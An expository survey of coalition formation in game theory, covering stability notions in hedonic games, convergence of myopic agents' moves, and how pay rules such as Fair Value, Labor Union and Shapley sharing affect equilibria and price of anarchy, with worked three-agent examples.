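# How self-interested agents with limited rationality form teams: dynamics, convergence and stability

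## What does it mean for a division into teams to be stable?

In coalition formation, agents with separate interests sort themselves into teams. The agents may be people, firms, countries, robots or computer programs, and the teams may be clubs, trade unions, military alliances or groups of machines that share a task. Economists and game theorists built the first models, and researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many programs or robots acting at once, now do much of the work. They want to know which divisions into teams will last when every agent looks after its own payoff and nobody can assign agents to teams.

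A coalition, or team, is a group of agents who act together; an agent on its own counts as a team of one. A coalition structure, or partition, divides the agents into teams so that each agent is in exactly one. The number of possible partitions rises from five for three agents to 115,975 for ten. The five partitions of three agents are everyone alone, everyone together (the grand coalition), and three that pair two agents and leave the third alone.

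Roughly, a partition of agents into teams is stable when no agent or group of agents has both an incentive to move, given the payoffs, and the ability to do so. Their ability to move depends on who may leave a team, who may enter and who may object. These rules differ between, for example, a criminal gang and a shared flat, so the literature has several notions of stability.

### Shared value and ranked teams

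In the older of the two basic models, a characteristic function v gives the total value v(S) that the members of each possible team S can produce together and must then split. An outcome consists of a partition of the agents into teams and a payoff x(i) for each agent i, where the payoffs inside each team add up to what that team produces. The outcome is in the core if no group could break away and split its own total so as to give every member more than they get now. Equivalently, for every S, the payoffs of its members must sum to at least v(S).

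Suppose any two of three workers can do a job worth 90 euros, a worker alone earns nothing, and adding the third worker to a pair produces nothing more. A core outcome would have to pay every pair at least 90 euros. The three pairs' pay would then sum to at least 270 euros, which counts each worker twice, so total pay would have to be at least 135 euros. No partition produces more than 90, so the core is empty. Whatever two workers agree on, the one left out can offer one of them a better deal. If all three together could produce 135 euros or more, an equal split would give every pair at least 90, and the core would not be empty.

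The other model, the hedonic game, leaves the splitting out. Each agent ranks the teams it could belong to and cares only about which one it is in, not how the outsiders group themselves. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) uses a standard example with three agents. Each would rather be in a pair than alone, and alone than in a team of three. Agent 1 prefers 2 to 3 as a partner, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2.

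The idea goes back to Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, who assumed that each person's utility depends on the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. They found, to their surprise, that reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome (one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses) could require transfers between coalitions. They also introduced two concepts of "individual stability", from which most of the notions below derive. The subject caught on only two decades later. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) studied the core of games in which agents care only about which team they are in, and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also studied stability against moves by single agents.

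Writing down each agent's full ranking of teams is impractical in all but the smallest games, since each of 20 agents could belong to 524,288 different teams. In the additively separable games of Bogomolnaia and Jackson, each agent assigns a number to every other agent, positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and its utility for a team is the sum of its numbers for the other members. Twenty agents then need 19 numbers each, or 380 in total. Two agents' numbers for each other can differ, so an agent may like one that dislikes it.

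A fixed pay rule turns the first model into the second. If the three workers must always split their team's earnings equally, each earns 45 in a pair, 30 in the full team and nothing alone. Each worker then has a fixed ranking of teams and nothing left to bargain over.

### States, deviations and dynamics

The state of the process is the current partition, together with the current payoffs where there is value to share. A deviation is a move by one agent or a group out of their current teams that benefits those who move. A single agent can join an existing team or go off alone, while everyone else stays put. A dynamic is a sequence of such moves. The agents start from some partition, often the one where all are alone. One of them makes a permitted move, which may make another want to move. If the agents reach a partition from which the rules permit no further move, the process stops, and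 that partition is stable under those rules.

Research on hedonic games long focused mostly on whether stable partitions exist and how hard they are to compute. In *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) point out that this work tacitly assumes a central authority that collects everyone's preferences, computes a stable partition and imposes it. Without such an authority, the agents have to reach a stable partition through their own moves. Convergence from a given starting partition is possible if some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition. It is necessary if every sequence does, in which case the agents need no coordinator. If convergence is possible but not necessary, a coordinator could still lead the agents to a stable partition by choosing the order of moves.

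Even when a stable partition exists, agents may be unable to reach it. Brandt and colleagues describe games in which the grand coalition is the only stable partition, yet agents who start elsewhere can never reach it, whatever moves they make.

### How the agents fall short of full rationality

The models all assume self-interested agents with limited rationality, but they differ in which limit they impose. The most common limit is myopia. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, call players myopic if they ignore how their decisions will affect what others decide later. A myopic agent switches teams whenever doing so makes it better off immediately, even if its arrival will drive away the teammate it wanted to join. Every notion of stability defined below assumes myopic agents.

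Agents may also make errors, usually choosing the better option but sometimes a worse one. In many such models, agents are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff.

Memory and foresight both change how an agent responds to its present situation. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) studies agents who value another agent less after it leaves their team, or more after it joins them. An agent with limited foresight looks only a few moves ahead before it leaves a team.

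An agent may also not know what a team is worth and have to learn it from experience. Or it may have all the data but still be unable to calculate what the teams are worth, because there are too many of them or because valuing even one is computationally hard.

### Who may object to a move

Four of the standard notions concern moves by a single agent and differ only in whose consent the mover needs. The core concerns groups.

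- *Nash stability*: no single agent gains by moving to another existing team or going alone. Nobody else has a say.
- *Individual stability*: no single agent can gain by a move that leaves every member of the receiving team no worse off. Each member of the receiving team in effect has a veto over newcomers.
- *Contractual Nash stability*: no single agent can gain by a move that leaves every remaining member of its old team no worse off. Here the veto lies with the people the mover would leave behind.
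- *Contractual individual stability*: no single agent can gain by a move that leaves every member of both the old and the new team no worse off.
- *The core*: no group can form a new team of its own in which all its members are better off.

An agent who leaves a team to be alone has no receiving team that could refuse it, and an agent who starts out alone has no old team that could stop it from leaving.

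Both vetoes have real-world examples. Brandt and colleagues note that the European Union (under Article 49 of its treaty) and NATO (under Article 10 of its treaty) admit a new member only if all existing members agree, and that flatmates usually require the same. For contractual Nash stability, Sung and Dimitrov suggest the example of a criminal underworld divided into gangs, where joining a gang is easier than getting permission to leave one.

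Vetoes are the extreme case of a vote. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, place all four single-agent notions on one scale with two quotas between 0 and 1. In the receiving team, count the members who strictly want the newcomer in and those who strictly want it out, and ignore the indifferent. The move passes if

number in favour ≥ q(in) × (number in favour + number against),

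and a second quota, q(out), applies in the same way to the team the mover is leaving. Setting both quotas to 0 gives Nash stability. Individual stability has q(in) = 1 and q(out) = 0, contractual Nash stability has them the other way round, and contractual individual stability sets both to 1. A quota of one half means a majority vote, with ties going to the mover. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, take up majority votes because unanimity, though treaty organisations use it, may be impractical or even undesirable in smaller groups.

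### Three agents and five partitions

These notions differ in a small additively separable game. Agents a and b value each other at 2, and a and c value each other at 1. Agent b values c at −3, but c values b at +3.

| Partition | Utility of a, b, c | Nash | Individual | Contractual Nash | Contractual individual | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
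| {a,b}, {c} | 2, 2, 0 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {a,c}, {b} | 1, 0, 1 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| {b,c}, {a} | 0, −3, 3 | no | no | no | no | no |
| {a,b,c} | 3, −1, 4 | no | no | yes | yes | no |

In the partition {a,b},{c}, agent c wants to join the other two because its utility would rise from 0 to 4. Agent a would also gain, going from 2 to 3, but b would fall from 2 to −1. The partition is therefore not Nash stable, but it is individually stable because b would object. It is not contractually Nash stable, because c is alone and has no teammates to block its departure. The partition is in the core. Agent b already has its favourite team, so it would not join a breakaway group, and a can get at most 1 without b, so it would not leave with c.

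In the partition {a,c},{b}, agent a would rather be with b, and b would welcome it, but c would drop from 1 to 0. Agent c would also rather be with b, but b would refuse, and a would not want c to leave. The partition is not individually stable, because a wants to join b and b would accept. It is contractually individually stable and contractually Nash stable, because the agent left behind would object to either move. It is not in the core, because a and b would both gain by pairing up.

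The grand coalition has the highest total utility of the five partitions, 6 compared with 4 for {a,b},{c}. But b would rather leave, because going alone would raise its utility from −1 to 0. Since b would not need any team to accept it, the partition is not Nash stable, individually stable or in the core. It is stable only under the two contractual notions, which let a and c stop b from leaving.

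The remaining two partitions are not stable in any sense. When all three agents are alone, a and b can both gain by pairing up, without hurting c. In {b,c},{a}, where b's value for being with c is −3, both b and c would be better off if a joined them.

No partition in the table is Nash stable, so agents who need nobody's consent to move keep cycling through partitions. If any member of the receiving team can veto a newcomer, every sequence of moves, from any starting partition, ends at {a,b},{c} after at most three moves, so convergence is necessary. If the team decides by majority vote instead, c's request to join a and b gets one vote for and one against, the tie lets c in, and the game again has no stable partition.

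When both the team an agent leaves and the team it joins can veto the move, every sequence of moves also ends, but the outcome depends on who moves first. For example, agents a, b and c all start alone. If a and b pair up first, they stay together, and the total utility is 4. If a and c pair up first, c can veto a's departure, and the total stays at 2.

### Which notions imply which

A partition that withstands a set of moves also withstands any subset of them, so Nash stability implies both individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and each of these implies contractual individual stability. Individual stability and contractual Nash stability do not imply each other. The partition {a,b},{c} is individually stable but not contractually Nash stable, while {a,c},{b} is contractually Nash stable but not individually stable.

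The core does not fit into this hierarchy. A partition can be in the core without being Nash stable, as {a,b},{c} is, because a Nash deviator can join a team that does not want them, whereas a breakaway group contains only willing members. A partition can also be Nash stable without being in the core. Suppose four reasonably content colleagues work in two pairs, Ann with Bob and Carol with Dave. Ann and Carol would rather work together, but Ann cannot bear Dave and Carol cannot bear Bob. Neither will join the other's pair, and nobody else wants to move, so the partition is Nash stable. It is not in the core, because Ann and Carol would leave together to form their own pair.

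A partition in the core can fail to be individually stable when some agents are indifferent. For example, suppose a and b are each alone, a would rather be with b, and b is indifferent. This partition is in the core, since b has nothing to gain from pairing up, but it is not individually stable, since a can join b without making b worse off. Sung and Dimitrov address this with the strict core, which also rules out breakaways where some members gain and the others are indifferent. A partition in the strict core is both in the core and individually stable. The ordinary core implies only a weak form of individual stability, under which no agent can make a move that strictly benefits both itself and every member of the team it joins. If no agent is indifferent between two different teams, the core does imply individual stability.

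### When a stable partition is certain to exist

Of the stability notions that run from Nash stability to contractual individual stability (the double veto), only the last guarantees a stable partition in every hedonic game, as Zech and Bullinger note. Each move it permits raises the mover's utility and lowers nobody's, so the sum of all utilities rises with every move, which makes it a potential function. Since there are finitely many partitions and none can recur, every sequence of moves must end.

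Sung and Dimitrov prove a stronger result, which covers moves by whole groups and needs only rankings, not numerical utilities. The process starts from the grand coalition, and any group can form a new team if at least one of its members gains and nobody, inside or outside the group, loses. With n agents, each agent has 2^(n−1) possible teams, so it can improve its position at most 2^(n−1) − 1 times. The process therefore stops after at most n(2^(n−1) − 1) moves.

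Weaker consent rules give no such guarantee. In Aziz and Savani's example, agents 1 and 2 start together and 3 starts alone. Agent 2 leaves to join 3, who prefers this to being alone. Then 3 leaves to join 1, and 1 leaves to join 2, which restores the original partition. The partitions with all three agents alone or all together are also unstable, so the game has no individually stable partition, and its core is empty for the same reason. If 2 needs 1's consent to leave, however, the first move fails and the pair stays together.

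That security depends on keeping agents in teams they want to leave. In the three-agent game, it can keep b in the grand coalition with a utility of −1 when b would have 0 alone. However, no agent's utility ever falls under the double veto, so an agent can end up worse off than alone only if it started that way. Zech and Bullinger conclude that if everyone starts alone, the process always ends in a contractually individually stable partition in which no agent would rather be alone.

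## How well do teams perform when each agent moves to where it is paid most?

A well-chosen pay rule can make agents stop moving while leaving them free to go, unlike a double veto, which holds some agents in teams they want to leave. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies myopic workers who move whenever another company would pay them more. Under each of the paper's three pay rules, the workers always settle into an arrangement that produces at least half of what the best possible assignment would. The guarantee of one half depends on the assumption that a newcomer adds less to a larger team.

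### Companies, workers and three pay rules

There are n players and m parties, with m no larger than n. The parties are like companies and the players like their potential employees. Each player belongs to one party and can move to any other without asking. A party with members Q produces v(Q), and the function v may differ between parties, since companies have different technologies. An empty party produces nothing, and an extra member never lowers output. Write Q + i for team Q with player i added and Q − i for the team with i removed. The function v is submodular if, whenever team I is part of a larger team J and i is outside both,

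v(I + i) − v(I) ≥ v(J + i) − v(J).

A second translator adds less to an office than the first did. The total profit of a partition is the sum of what its parties produce.

The name for this property varies between versions of the work. In the preprint, Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010) call such games "convex", a term most game theorists use for the opposite case, in which a newcomer adds more to a larger team. In the abstract of the conference version, Augustine and colleagues call the value functions "concave". The journal version uses "submodular" throughout.

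All three pay rules start from a player's marginal contribution, the difference that the player makes to a team's output.

- *Fair Value* pay is the marginal contribution to the present team, v(Q) − v(Q − i), or what the team would lose if i left.
- *Labor Union* pay is the marginal contribution to those who joined earlier. If E is the set of present members who joined before i, then i earns v(E + i) − v(E).
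- *Shapley* pay, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of i's Labor Union pay over all the orders in which the members could have joined. As a formula, it is the sum, over every set T of i's teammates including the empty one, of [|T|! (|Q| − |T| − 1)! / |Q|!] × [v(T + i) − v(T)]. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

Labor Union and Shapley pay distribute everything the team produces. Fair Value pay gives each member what they would add if they joined last. Under submodularity, a member adds least when joining last, so total pay may be less than the team's profit. Augustine and colleagues regard the difference as the owners' share.

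A game with three players shows how much the rules can differ. Players a and b share a skill worth 3, b and c share one worth 2, and a and c share one worth 1. A team has a skill if at least one member has it. The game can be drawn as a graph in which players are points, skills are weighted edges, and a team is worth the total weight of the edges that touch it. Player a alone is worth 4, b alone 5 and c alone 3, while any two of them, or all three, are worth 6. There are two identical parties.

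When i leaves, the team loses only the skills that no teammate has, so Fair Value pay is the weight of i's edges to players outside the team. The formula printed in both the preprint and the journal version also adds half the weight of i's edges to its teammates. That formula gives the Shapley pay and does not follow from the definition of Fair Value. If all three players are in one team, any two cover all the skills, so each player's marginal contribution is 0, but the printed formula would pay out 6.

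| Partition | Total profit | Fair Value pay of a, b, c | Shapley pay of a, b, c | Labor Union pay of a, b, c, if they joined in that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 2, 0 |
| {a,b}, {c} | 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.5, 3.5, 3 | 4, 2, 3 |
| {b,c}, {a} | 10 | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 1 |
| {a,c}, {b} | 11 | 3, 5, 2 | 3.5, 5, 2.5 | 4, 5, 2 |

An equilibrium here is a state in which no player would earn more in another party. Under Fair Value and Shapley pay, the only equilibrium is {a,c},{b}, the partition with the highest total. {b,c},{a} is not an equilibrium under Fair Value, for instance, because c earns 1 and would earn 2 by joining a.

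### Why the moves stop

Under the double veto, every permitted move raises the sum of all utilities, so the moves eventually end. A quantity that rises in this way is called a potential function. A pay rule that has one also leads the players to an equilibrium, whoever moves first.

For Fair Value pay, total profit is such a function. Suppose player i leaves team A, with value function v, for team B, with value function w. Before the move i earns v(A) − v(A − i), and afterwards it earns w(B + i) − w(B). Its gain is therefore

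[w(B + i) − w(B)] − [v(A) − v(A − i)].

Total profit changes by [v(A − i) + w(B + i)] − [v(A) + w(B)], which is the same expression with its terms reordered. The change in a player's pay when it moves therefore equals the change in total profit, which makes total profit what game theorists call an exact potential. When c leaves b for a in the example, its pay rises from 1 to 2 and total profit rises from 10 to 11. The derivation does not use submodularity.

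Under Labor Union pay, an agent i that moves joins its new team last, so it earns exactly what it adds there. Its departure reduces the old team A's profit by v(A) − v(A − i). By submodularity, this loss is no more than i was earning, because i was paid its contribution to only the agents who joined before it. Total profit therefore rises by at least i's gain, and any excess goes to the old teammates who joined after i, since each moves up one place in the joining order.

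Total profit is not a potential under Shapley pay, because an agent can raise its own pay with a move that lowers total profit. Augustine and colleagues instead use a function P. For a team Q, P(Q) is the sum, over all non-empty sets T of its members, of [(|T| − 1)! (|Q| − |T|)! / |Q|!] × v(T). These weights make P(Q) − P(Q − i) equal to i's Shapley pay in Q. The calculation for Fair Value then works with P in place of the value function v, so the sum of P over all teams is an exact potential.

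### Why no equilibrium falls below half the optimum

The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability puts the best equilibrium in the denominator, so it measures the loss that would remain even if somebody could choose the equilibrium. Augustine and colleagues bound the price of anarchy by 2 with an inequality that holds in every state S, whether or not it is an equilibrium:

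2 × total(S) + gains(S) ≥ OPT.

Here OPT is the highest total profit that any partition achieves, and gains(S) is the sum of what each player would gain from its best single move if everyone else stayed put. A game with this property is called 2-nice, or β-nice if another number β replaces 2. In an equilibrium no player can gain by moving alone, so gains(S) = 0 and the total profit is at least half of OPT.

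The proof compares the present partition with the best one. For a given party, Q is the set of its present members and R is the set of members it would have in the best partition.

1. A player in R who is not yet in the party could move there and would earn v(Q + i) − v(Q). Its best available pay is at least that.
2. Add up these amounts over all the missing players. By submodularity, the sum is at least what they would add if they all arrived together, because most of them would then join a larger team.
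3. If they all arrived, the party would contain everyone in R and perhaps others, so it would produce at least v(R). The players in R therefore have best available pay of at least v(R) − v(Q) between them.
4. Sum over all parties. The best available pay of all players together is at least OPT − total(S).
5. Best available pay is present pay plus possible gains, and present pay adds up to at most total(S). Hence total(S) + gains(S) ≥ OPT − total(S), which is the inequality.

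The proof requires only that a newcomer earn at least its marginal contribution and that the parties pay out no more than they produce. Shapley pay also meets the first condition, because it averages a player's marginal contributions to the whole team and to smaller groups, and those to smaller groups are at least as large. In *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2012) prove the same bound for players who divide their effort among several projects. With diminishing returns, any rule that pays players at least their marginal contribution has a price of anarchy of at most 2. For Shapley pay in the team setting, Augustine and colleagues tighten the bound to 2 − 1/n.

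The guarantee concerns output, and under Fair Value pay the workers may receive little of it. Suppose two companies each produce 1 if they have at least one worker, and four workers are split evenly between them. Total profit is 2, the maximum. But each worker earns 0, because their company would produce just as much without them. They would also earn 0 at the other company, so this is an equilibrium.

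A designer who can choose the pay rule may be able to guarantee more than half of the optimum. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) use linear programming to find the best rule when a resource's value depends only on how many agents choose it. In covering problems, where a resource's value counts once however many agents choose it, the best rule guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, which is a price of anarchy of about 1.58.

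### How quickly output becomes acceptable

The inequality also gives a lower bound on how fast total profit grows on the way to equilibrium. If the player with the most to gain always moves next, its gain is at least the average, gains(S)/n, which by the inequality is at least (OPT − 2 × total(S))/n. Under Fair Value and Labor Union pay, total profit rises by at least the mover's gain. So as long as total profit is below OPT/2, each move closes at least a fraction 2/n of the distance to OPT/2.

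That distance is at most OPT/2 at the start, so after t moves it is at most (1 − 2/n)^t × OPT/2, and therefore at most e^(−2t/n) × OPT/2. Setting t to (n/2) ln(1/ε), rounded up, reduces the distance to at most ε × OPT/2. The total is then at least (1 − ε)/2 of the optimum, whatever the starting point. With 100 players and ε = 0.01, 231 moves are enough to reach 49.5% of the optimum. The total then stays at or above that level, because improving moves never lower it.

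Deciding who moves requires comparing all the players' possible gains, which independent agents may not be able to do. The bound also does not cover Shapley pay, because moves that raise a player's own pay can then reduce output. Players may also keep moving long after they reach half the optimum, since in some potential games the number of moves before an equilibrium grows exponentially with the size of the game.

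Moving costs may stop players from moving for small raises. Augustine and colleagues show that if players move only for a raise of more than a fraction α of their current pay, the states in which nobody moves have at least 1/(2 + α) of the optimal total under both rules. For α = 10%, that is about 48%.

### What seniority pay changes

Under Fair Value pay, a player's income can fall even if the player does nothing. For example, player a earns 4 alone in a party but only 1 after b joins. Under Labor Union pay, a player's income never falls while it stays in its party. Newcomers queue behind existing members, so a still earns 4 after b joins. If someone ahead of a player leaves, that player's pay stays the same or rises.

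This lets players settle very quickly if they all start unaffiliated, with pay of 0, and each in turn picks the party that pays it most. The first player has no reason to move later, because its pay cannot fall and the other parties only become less attractive as they fill up. The same applies to each player after it, so the players are in equilibrium after n moves.

The result depends on the order in which the players arrive. In the shared-skills example, suppose they arrive in the order a, b, c. Player a joins an empty party and earns 4. Player b would earn 2 with a and 5 alone, so it joins the other party, which is still empty. Player c would add 2 to a's party and 1 to b's, so it joins a. The final parties are {a,c} and {b}, with the optimal total of 11.

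If they instead arrive in the order c, a, b, player c earns 3 in the first party. Player a would earn 3 with c and 4 alone, so it takes the other party. Player b would earn 2 with a and 3 with c, so it joins c. The outcome is {b,c},{a}, with a total of 10. Nobody then moves, because b and c would each drop from 3 to 2 by joining a, and a would earn nothing by joining a team that already has all the skills.

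Total output would rise by one unit if c moved to a's party, and c would do so under Fair Value or Shapley pay. Under seniority pay, c stays because it still earns 3 for having come first, although its team would now lose only 1 without it. If b had joined that team before c, c would earn 1 and would leave. Of the six possible arrival orders, the two in which b comes last end with a total output of 10, and the other four end with 11.

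The arrival process is the same as a well-known auction method in which items arrive one by one and each goes immediately to the bidder who gains the most value from it. This greedy method guarantees half the optimum for the worst arrival order, and *Online Submodular Welfare Maximization* (2017) notes that no method can guarantee more. A random order raises the proven guarantee slightly, to 50.52% in the same paper and to 50.96% in *Online Submodular Maximization* (2018), which has a much shorter proof.

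Less is known about other starting points. Suppose every player earns at least 1 at the start, nobody can ever earn more than W, and players move only for a raise of more than a fraction α. A player's pay never falls between moves, so each player can move only about log(W)/α times, and the total for all n players is at most on the order of (n/α) log W moves. If W = 1,000 and α = 10%, no player can move more than 72 times. This bound requires the minimum to apply to each player's pay. The preprint assumes only that every team produces at least 1, so a latecomer could start with pay close to zero and get many more raises.

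This argument fails when players move for any raise, however small. Augustine and colleagues leave open whether any dynamic takes Labor Union games to an exact equilibrium in a number of moves polynomial in n and log W. The n-move result does not settle the question for players who already have jobs, because they would first have to resign and earn nothing, which no self-interested player with positive pay would do.

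### The best equilibrium under each rule

Fair Value and Labor Union pay both have a price of stability of 1. Every improving move raises total profit, so no player has an improving move when total profit is at its maximum. Under Labor Union pay, no group of players can all gain by leaving the best partition together.

Under Shapley pay, the best partition may not be an equilibrium. Augustine and colleagues give an example with two companies, rescaled here to ten workers. In the first company, nine of the workers each add 10 to output and the tenth adds 9, regardless of who else works there. The second company produces 90 as long as it has at least one worker. Total output is highest, at 180, when the tenth worker is in the second company and the others are in the first. But Shapley pay splits the second company's 90 equally among its workers, so anyone in the first company can move there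 and earn 45 instead of 10, although they add nothing to its output. Others follow until the second company has at least eight workers. Total output is 110 in the best equilibrium, where two workers remain in the first company, and 99 in the worst.

For n workers, the price of stability in this example is 2 − 4/(n + 1) and the price of anarchy is 2 − 2/(n + 1), so with many workers even the best equilibrium loses almost half the possible output. The other two rules would pay nothing to a second worker who adds no output. If two workers joined the second company, both would earn 0 under Fair Value, but only the junior one would earn 0 under Labor Union.

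Weighting the players differently does not solve the problem. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) cites an earlier result of Marden and Wierman for weighted Shapley values, which average over joining orders with unequal probabilities. For some submodular value functions, the best equilibrium has only half the optimal total, whatever the weights. Labor Union pay also distributes the whole profit, but this result does not apply to it because the pay depends on the order in which agents joined as well as on who is in the team.

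### Pay that does not follow contribution

Many real teams split their earnings equally, and then there may be no equilibrium. Suppose there are two companies, and a strong worker produces 10 and a weak one 2 in either company, whether they work alone or together. If they share a company, each gets 6, so the strong worker leaves for the other company to earn 10 alone. The weak worker then follows to earn 6 instead of 2, and the moves repeat forever. Under any of the three marginal rules, the strong worker would always get 10 and the weak one 2, so neither would have a reason to move.

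When equilibria exist under equal shares, their total output can be low. In an example by Bachrach and colleagues, a skilled worker can add 10 to a common project with nine other, almost unproductive, participants. The worker's equal share of that 10 is only 1, so the worker chooses a private project worth 2, and total output is about 2 instead of about 10. They show that with diminishing returns and at most k participants per project, equal splitting can reduce total output by a factor of up to k. *Profit Sharing and Efficiency in Utility Games* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2017) derives tight bounds on the price of anarchy for equal sharing and for two marginal rules, which pay a player either what they add on joining or what the team would lose if they left.

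If pay ignores what teams produce, total output can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns devices that train machine-learning models in groups, gives an example with two participants who each produce 1/2 alone and ρ together. The pay rule charges each of them 1 for being in the pair, so they stay apart and produce 1 in total, however large ρ is. This rule never pays out more than the participants produce, so staying within the budget does not ensure a reasonable outcome.

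A further complication arises when joining costs the agent something. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that has a fixed budget B to attract contributors, such as video makers. Contributor i has a private cost c(i) and decides whether to join. Under their main rule, a member of the team S receives

B × [v(S) − v(S − i)] / v(S).

Agent i gains by joining when this payment exceeds its cost c(i), or equivalently when v(S) × (1 − c(i)/B) exceeds v(S − i). The platform's value, multiplied by (1 − c(i)/B) for every member i, therefore rises with each improving decision, so this product is a potential function. If no cost exceeds a fraction λ of the budget, the price of anarchy is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ), or 2.01 for λ = 1%. No deterministic rule that ignores the costs can guarantee a ratio below 2.

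Anagnostides and colleagues found, to their surprise, that Shapley pay does worse in this setting. If the platform divides the budget in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no equilibrium, even when every cost is a tiny fraction of the budget. In Augustine's games, a team divides its own profit, so Shapley pay is the difference between two values of P. Dividing a fixed budget instead means dividing each Shapley value by v(S), and the game then no longer has a potential function.

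### When teammates need each other

Agents are complements when a newcomer adds more to a larger team, as a goalkeeper does to ten outfield players. This reverses the inequality that defines submodularity, and each of the three pay rules then loses at least one of the properties it has under submodularity.

A team can't afford Fair Value pay when its job needs all of its members. If a job worth 10 needs two people, the team would lose 10 if either one left, so it owes each of them 10, or 20 in total. Total profit is still an exact potential and the agents still settle, but someone outside the team has to pay the difference.

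Under Labor Union pay, agents can keep moving forever without converging. Suppose there are two companies, and in either one a lone worker produces nothing, a pair produces 10 and a team of three produces 20. In a pair, the worker who joined first earns 0 and the second earns 10. Suppose x and then y joined the first company, while z is alone in the second. Player x moves to join z and earns 10, which leaves y alone with nothing. Now z is the unpaid senior partner, so z moves to join y. Then y is senior and unpaid, so y moves to join x. The three are back where they started, except that the companies have swapped roles, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. It ends only if at some point the lone worker moves first and joins the pair, which raises output to its maximum of 20.

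The problem arises because workers' seniority resets whenever they move. If seniority followed a fixed ranking instead, such as age, the oldest worker's pay would not depend on anyone else, the second-oldest's would depend only on the oldest, and so on. The workers could then choose their companies in order of age, and none would have a reason to move again. Such a stable arrangement exists for every value function. The same is true under Shapley pay, because P is a potential whether or not v is submodular.

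Gopalakrishnan and colleagues study a model in which agents choose one or more projects and a rule divides what each project produces among its participants. They show that only the generalized weighted Shapley values guarantee an equilibrium in every game with given value functions, whatever choices the agents have. These rules put agents into priority classes and give them fixed weights within a class. A fixed ranking by age is the special case with one agent per class. A rule may apply the formula to a value function other than the true one, as Fair Value pay does, but a rule that must hand out exactly what the project produces has to use the true function. All these rules lead to potential games or a slight variation on them, so a designer who wants guaranteed equilibria has to work with potentials.

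Their theorem covers games in which agents can join several projects at once. If each agent picks only one, as when agents divide into teams, other rules may also work, and Marden and Wierman found one for a covering problem. Splitting output equally is still not guaranteed to work, as the example of the strong and the weak worker shows. It does work when output depends only on the number of workers, because equal shares are then the same as Shapley pay.

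Total output at an equilibrium can be far below what the agents could achieve. Suppose each of n agents can work on a private project or a common one, and any project with j workers produces w(j). Let w(1) = 1, and let each extra worker add at least as much as the one before. If everyone works privately, total output is n. An agent who moved to the empty common project would still work alone and earn no more than before, so everyone stays, whatever the pay rule. If they all worked on the common project, they would produce w(n). With ten agents and w(j) = j², that is 100 instead of 10.

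Equal shares never do worse than this ratio, w(n)/n. In equilibrium every agent earns at least 1, because it could always move to its place in the best assignment, where the presence of other agents would only raise its share. *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) shows that no rule has a better guarantee, and that agents reach the guaranteed level after one round in which each moves once. Paying each agent the value it would produce alone, regardless of who else is present, does equally well. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) extends the analysis to agents who cannot all observe one another. The best possible guarantee is the same no matter which agents can observe which others, and a rule for agents who cannot communicate at all achieves it.

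If a lone worker produces nothing, there is no guarantee of how well teams will perform. Everyone may stay away from a valuable project because nobody can start it alone, and Bachrach and colleagues point out that no pay rule prevents this. The problem can arise even when some workers are substitutes. In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013), workers with the same skill are substitutes, so a second programmer adds less than the first. With only one skill group, the usual bound of 2 applies, but with two groups that need each other, such as programmers and designers, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

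Agents who can talk to each other might start such a project together. Bachrach and colleagues therefore also study equilibria that no group wants to leave. The strong price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total output to the output of the worst such equilibrium. Even here, no rule can guarantee a ratio lower than the size of the team. Suppose a project produces n if all n agents work on it and nothing otherwise. Under any rule, at least one agent gets no more than 1. If that agent has a private project worth slightly more than 1, it will leave, and total output will fall from n to just over 1. The rule cannot prevent this because it divides each project's output without regard to outside offers. When projects have at most k participants and each extra unit of effort adds more than the last, Shapley pay and equal shares both achieve the best possible ratio, k. Bachrach and colleagues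 conclude that where people's efforts depend on each other, the loss can be kept small only by limiting the size of projects.

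## When do individual moves settle down, and when do they go round in circles?

Marginal pay rules make workers settle because each move raises some total. Most hedonic games have no pay rule. Agents prefer some teams to others, and whether they stop moving depends on how their preferences relate to each other and on who can refuse whom.

### A cycle and the veto that breaks it

In the three-agent game used earlier, a and b value each other at 2, a and c value each other at 1, b values c at −3, and c values b at 3. Suppose agents can move without anyone's consent, and a and b start together while c is alone. Agent c joins them, which raises its utility from 0 to 4. This lowers b's utility to −1, so b leaves to be alone. Agent a now has a utility of 1 with c, so it follows b and gets 2. The partition is {a,b},{c} again, and the same moves can repeat.

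No other order of moves would end the process, since none of the five partitions is Nash stable.

| Partition | A move that needs no consent | Moves if the receiving team can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | a joins b (0 to 2) | a pairs up with b or with c |
| {a,b}, {c} | c joins a and b (0 to 4) | none, because b refuses c |
| {a,b,c} | b leaves (−1 to 0) | b leaves |
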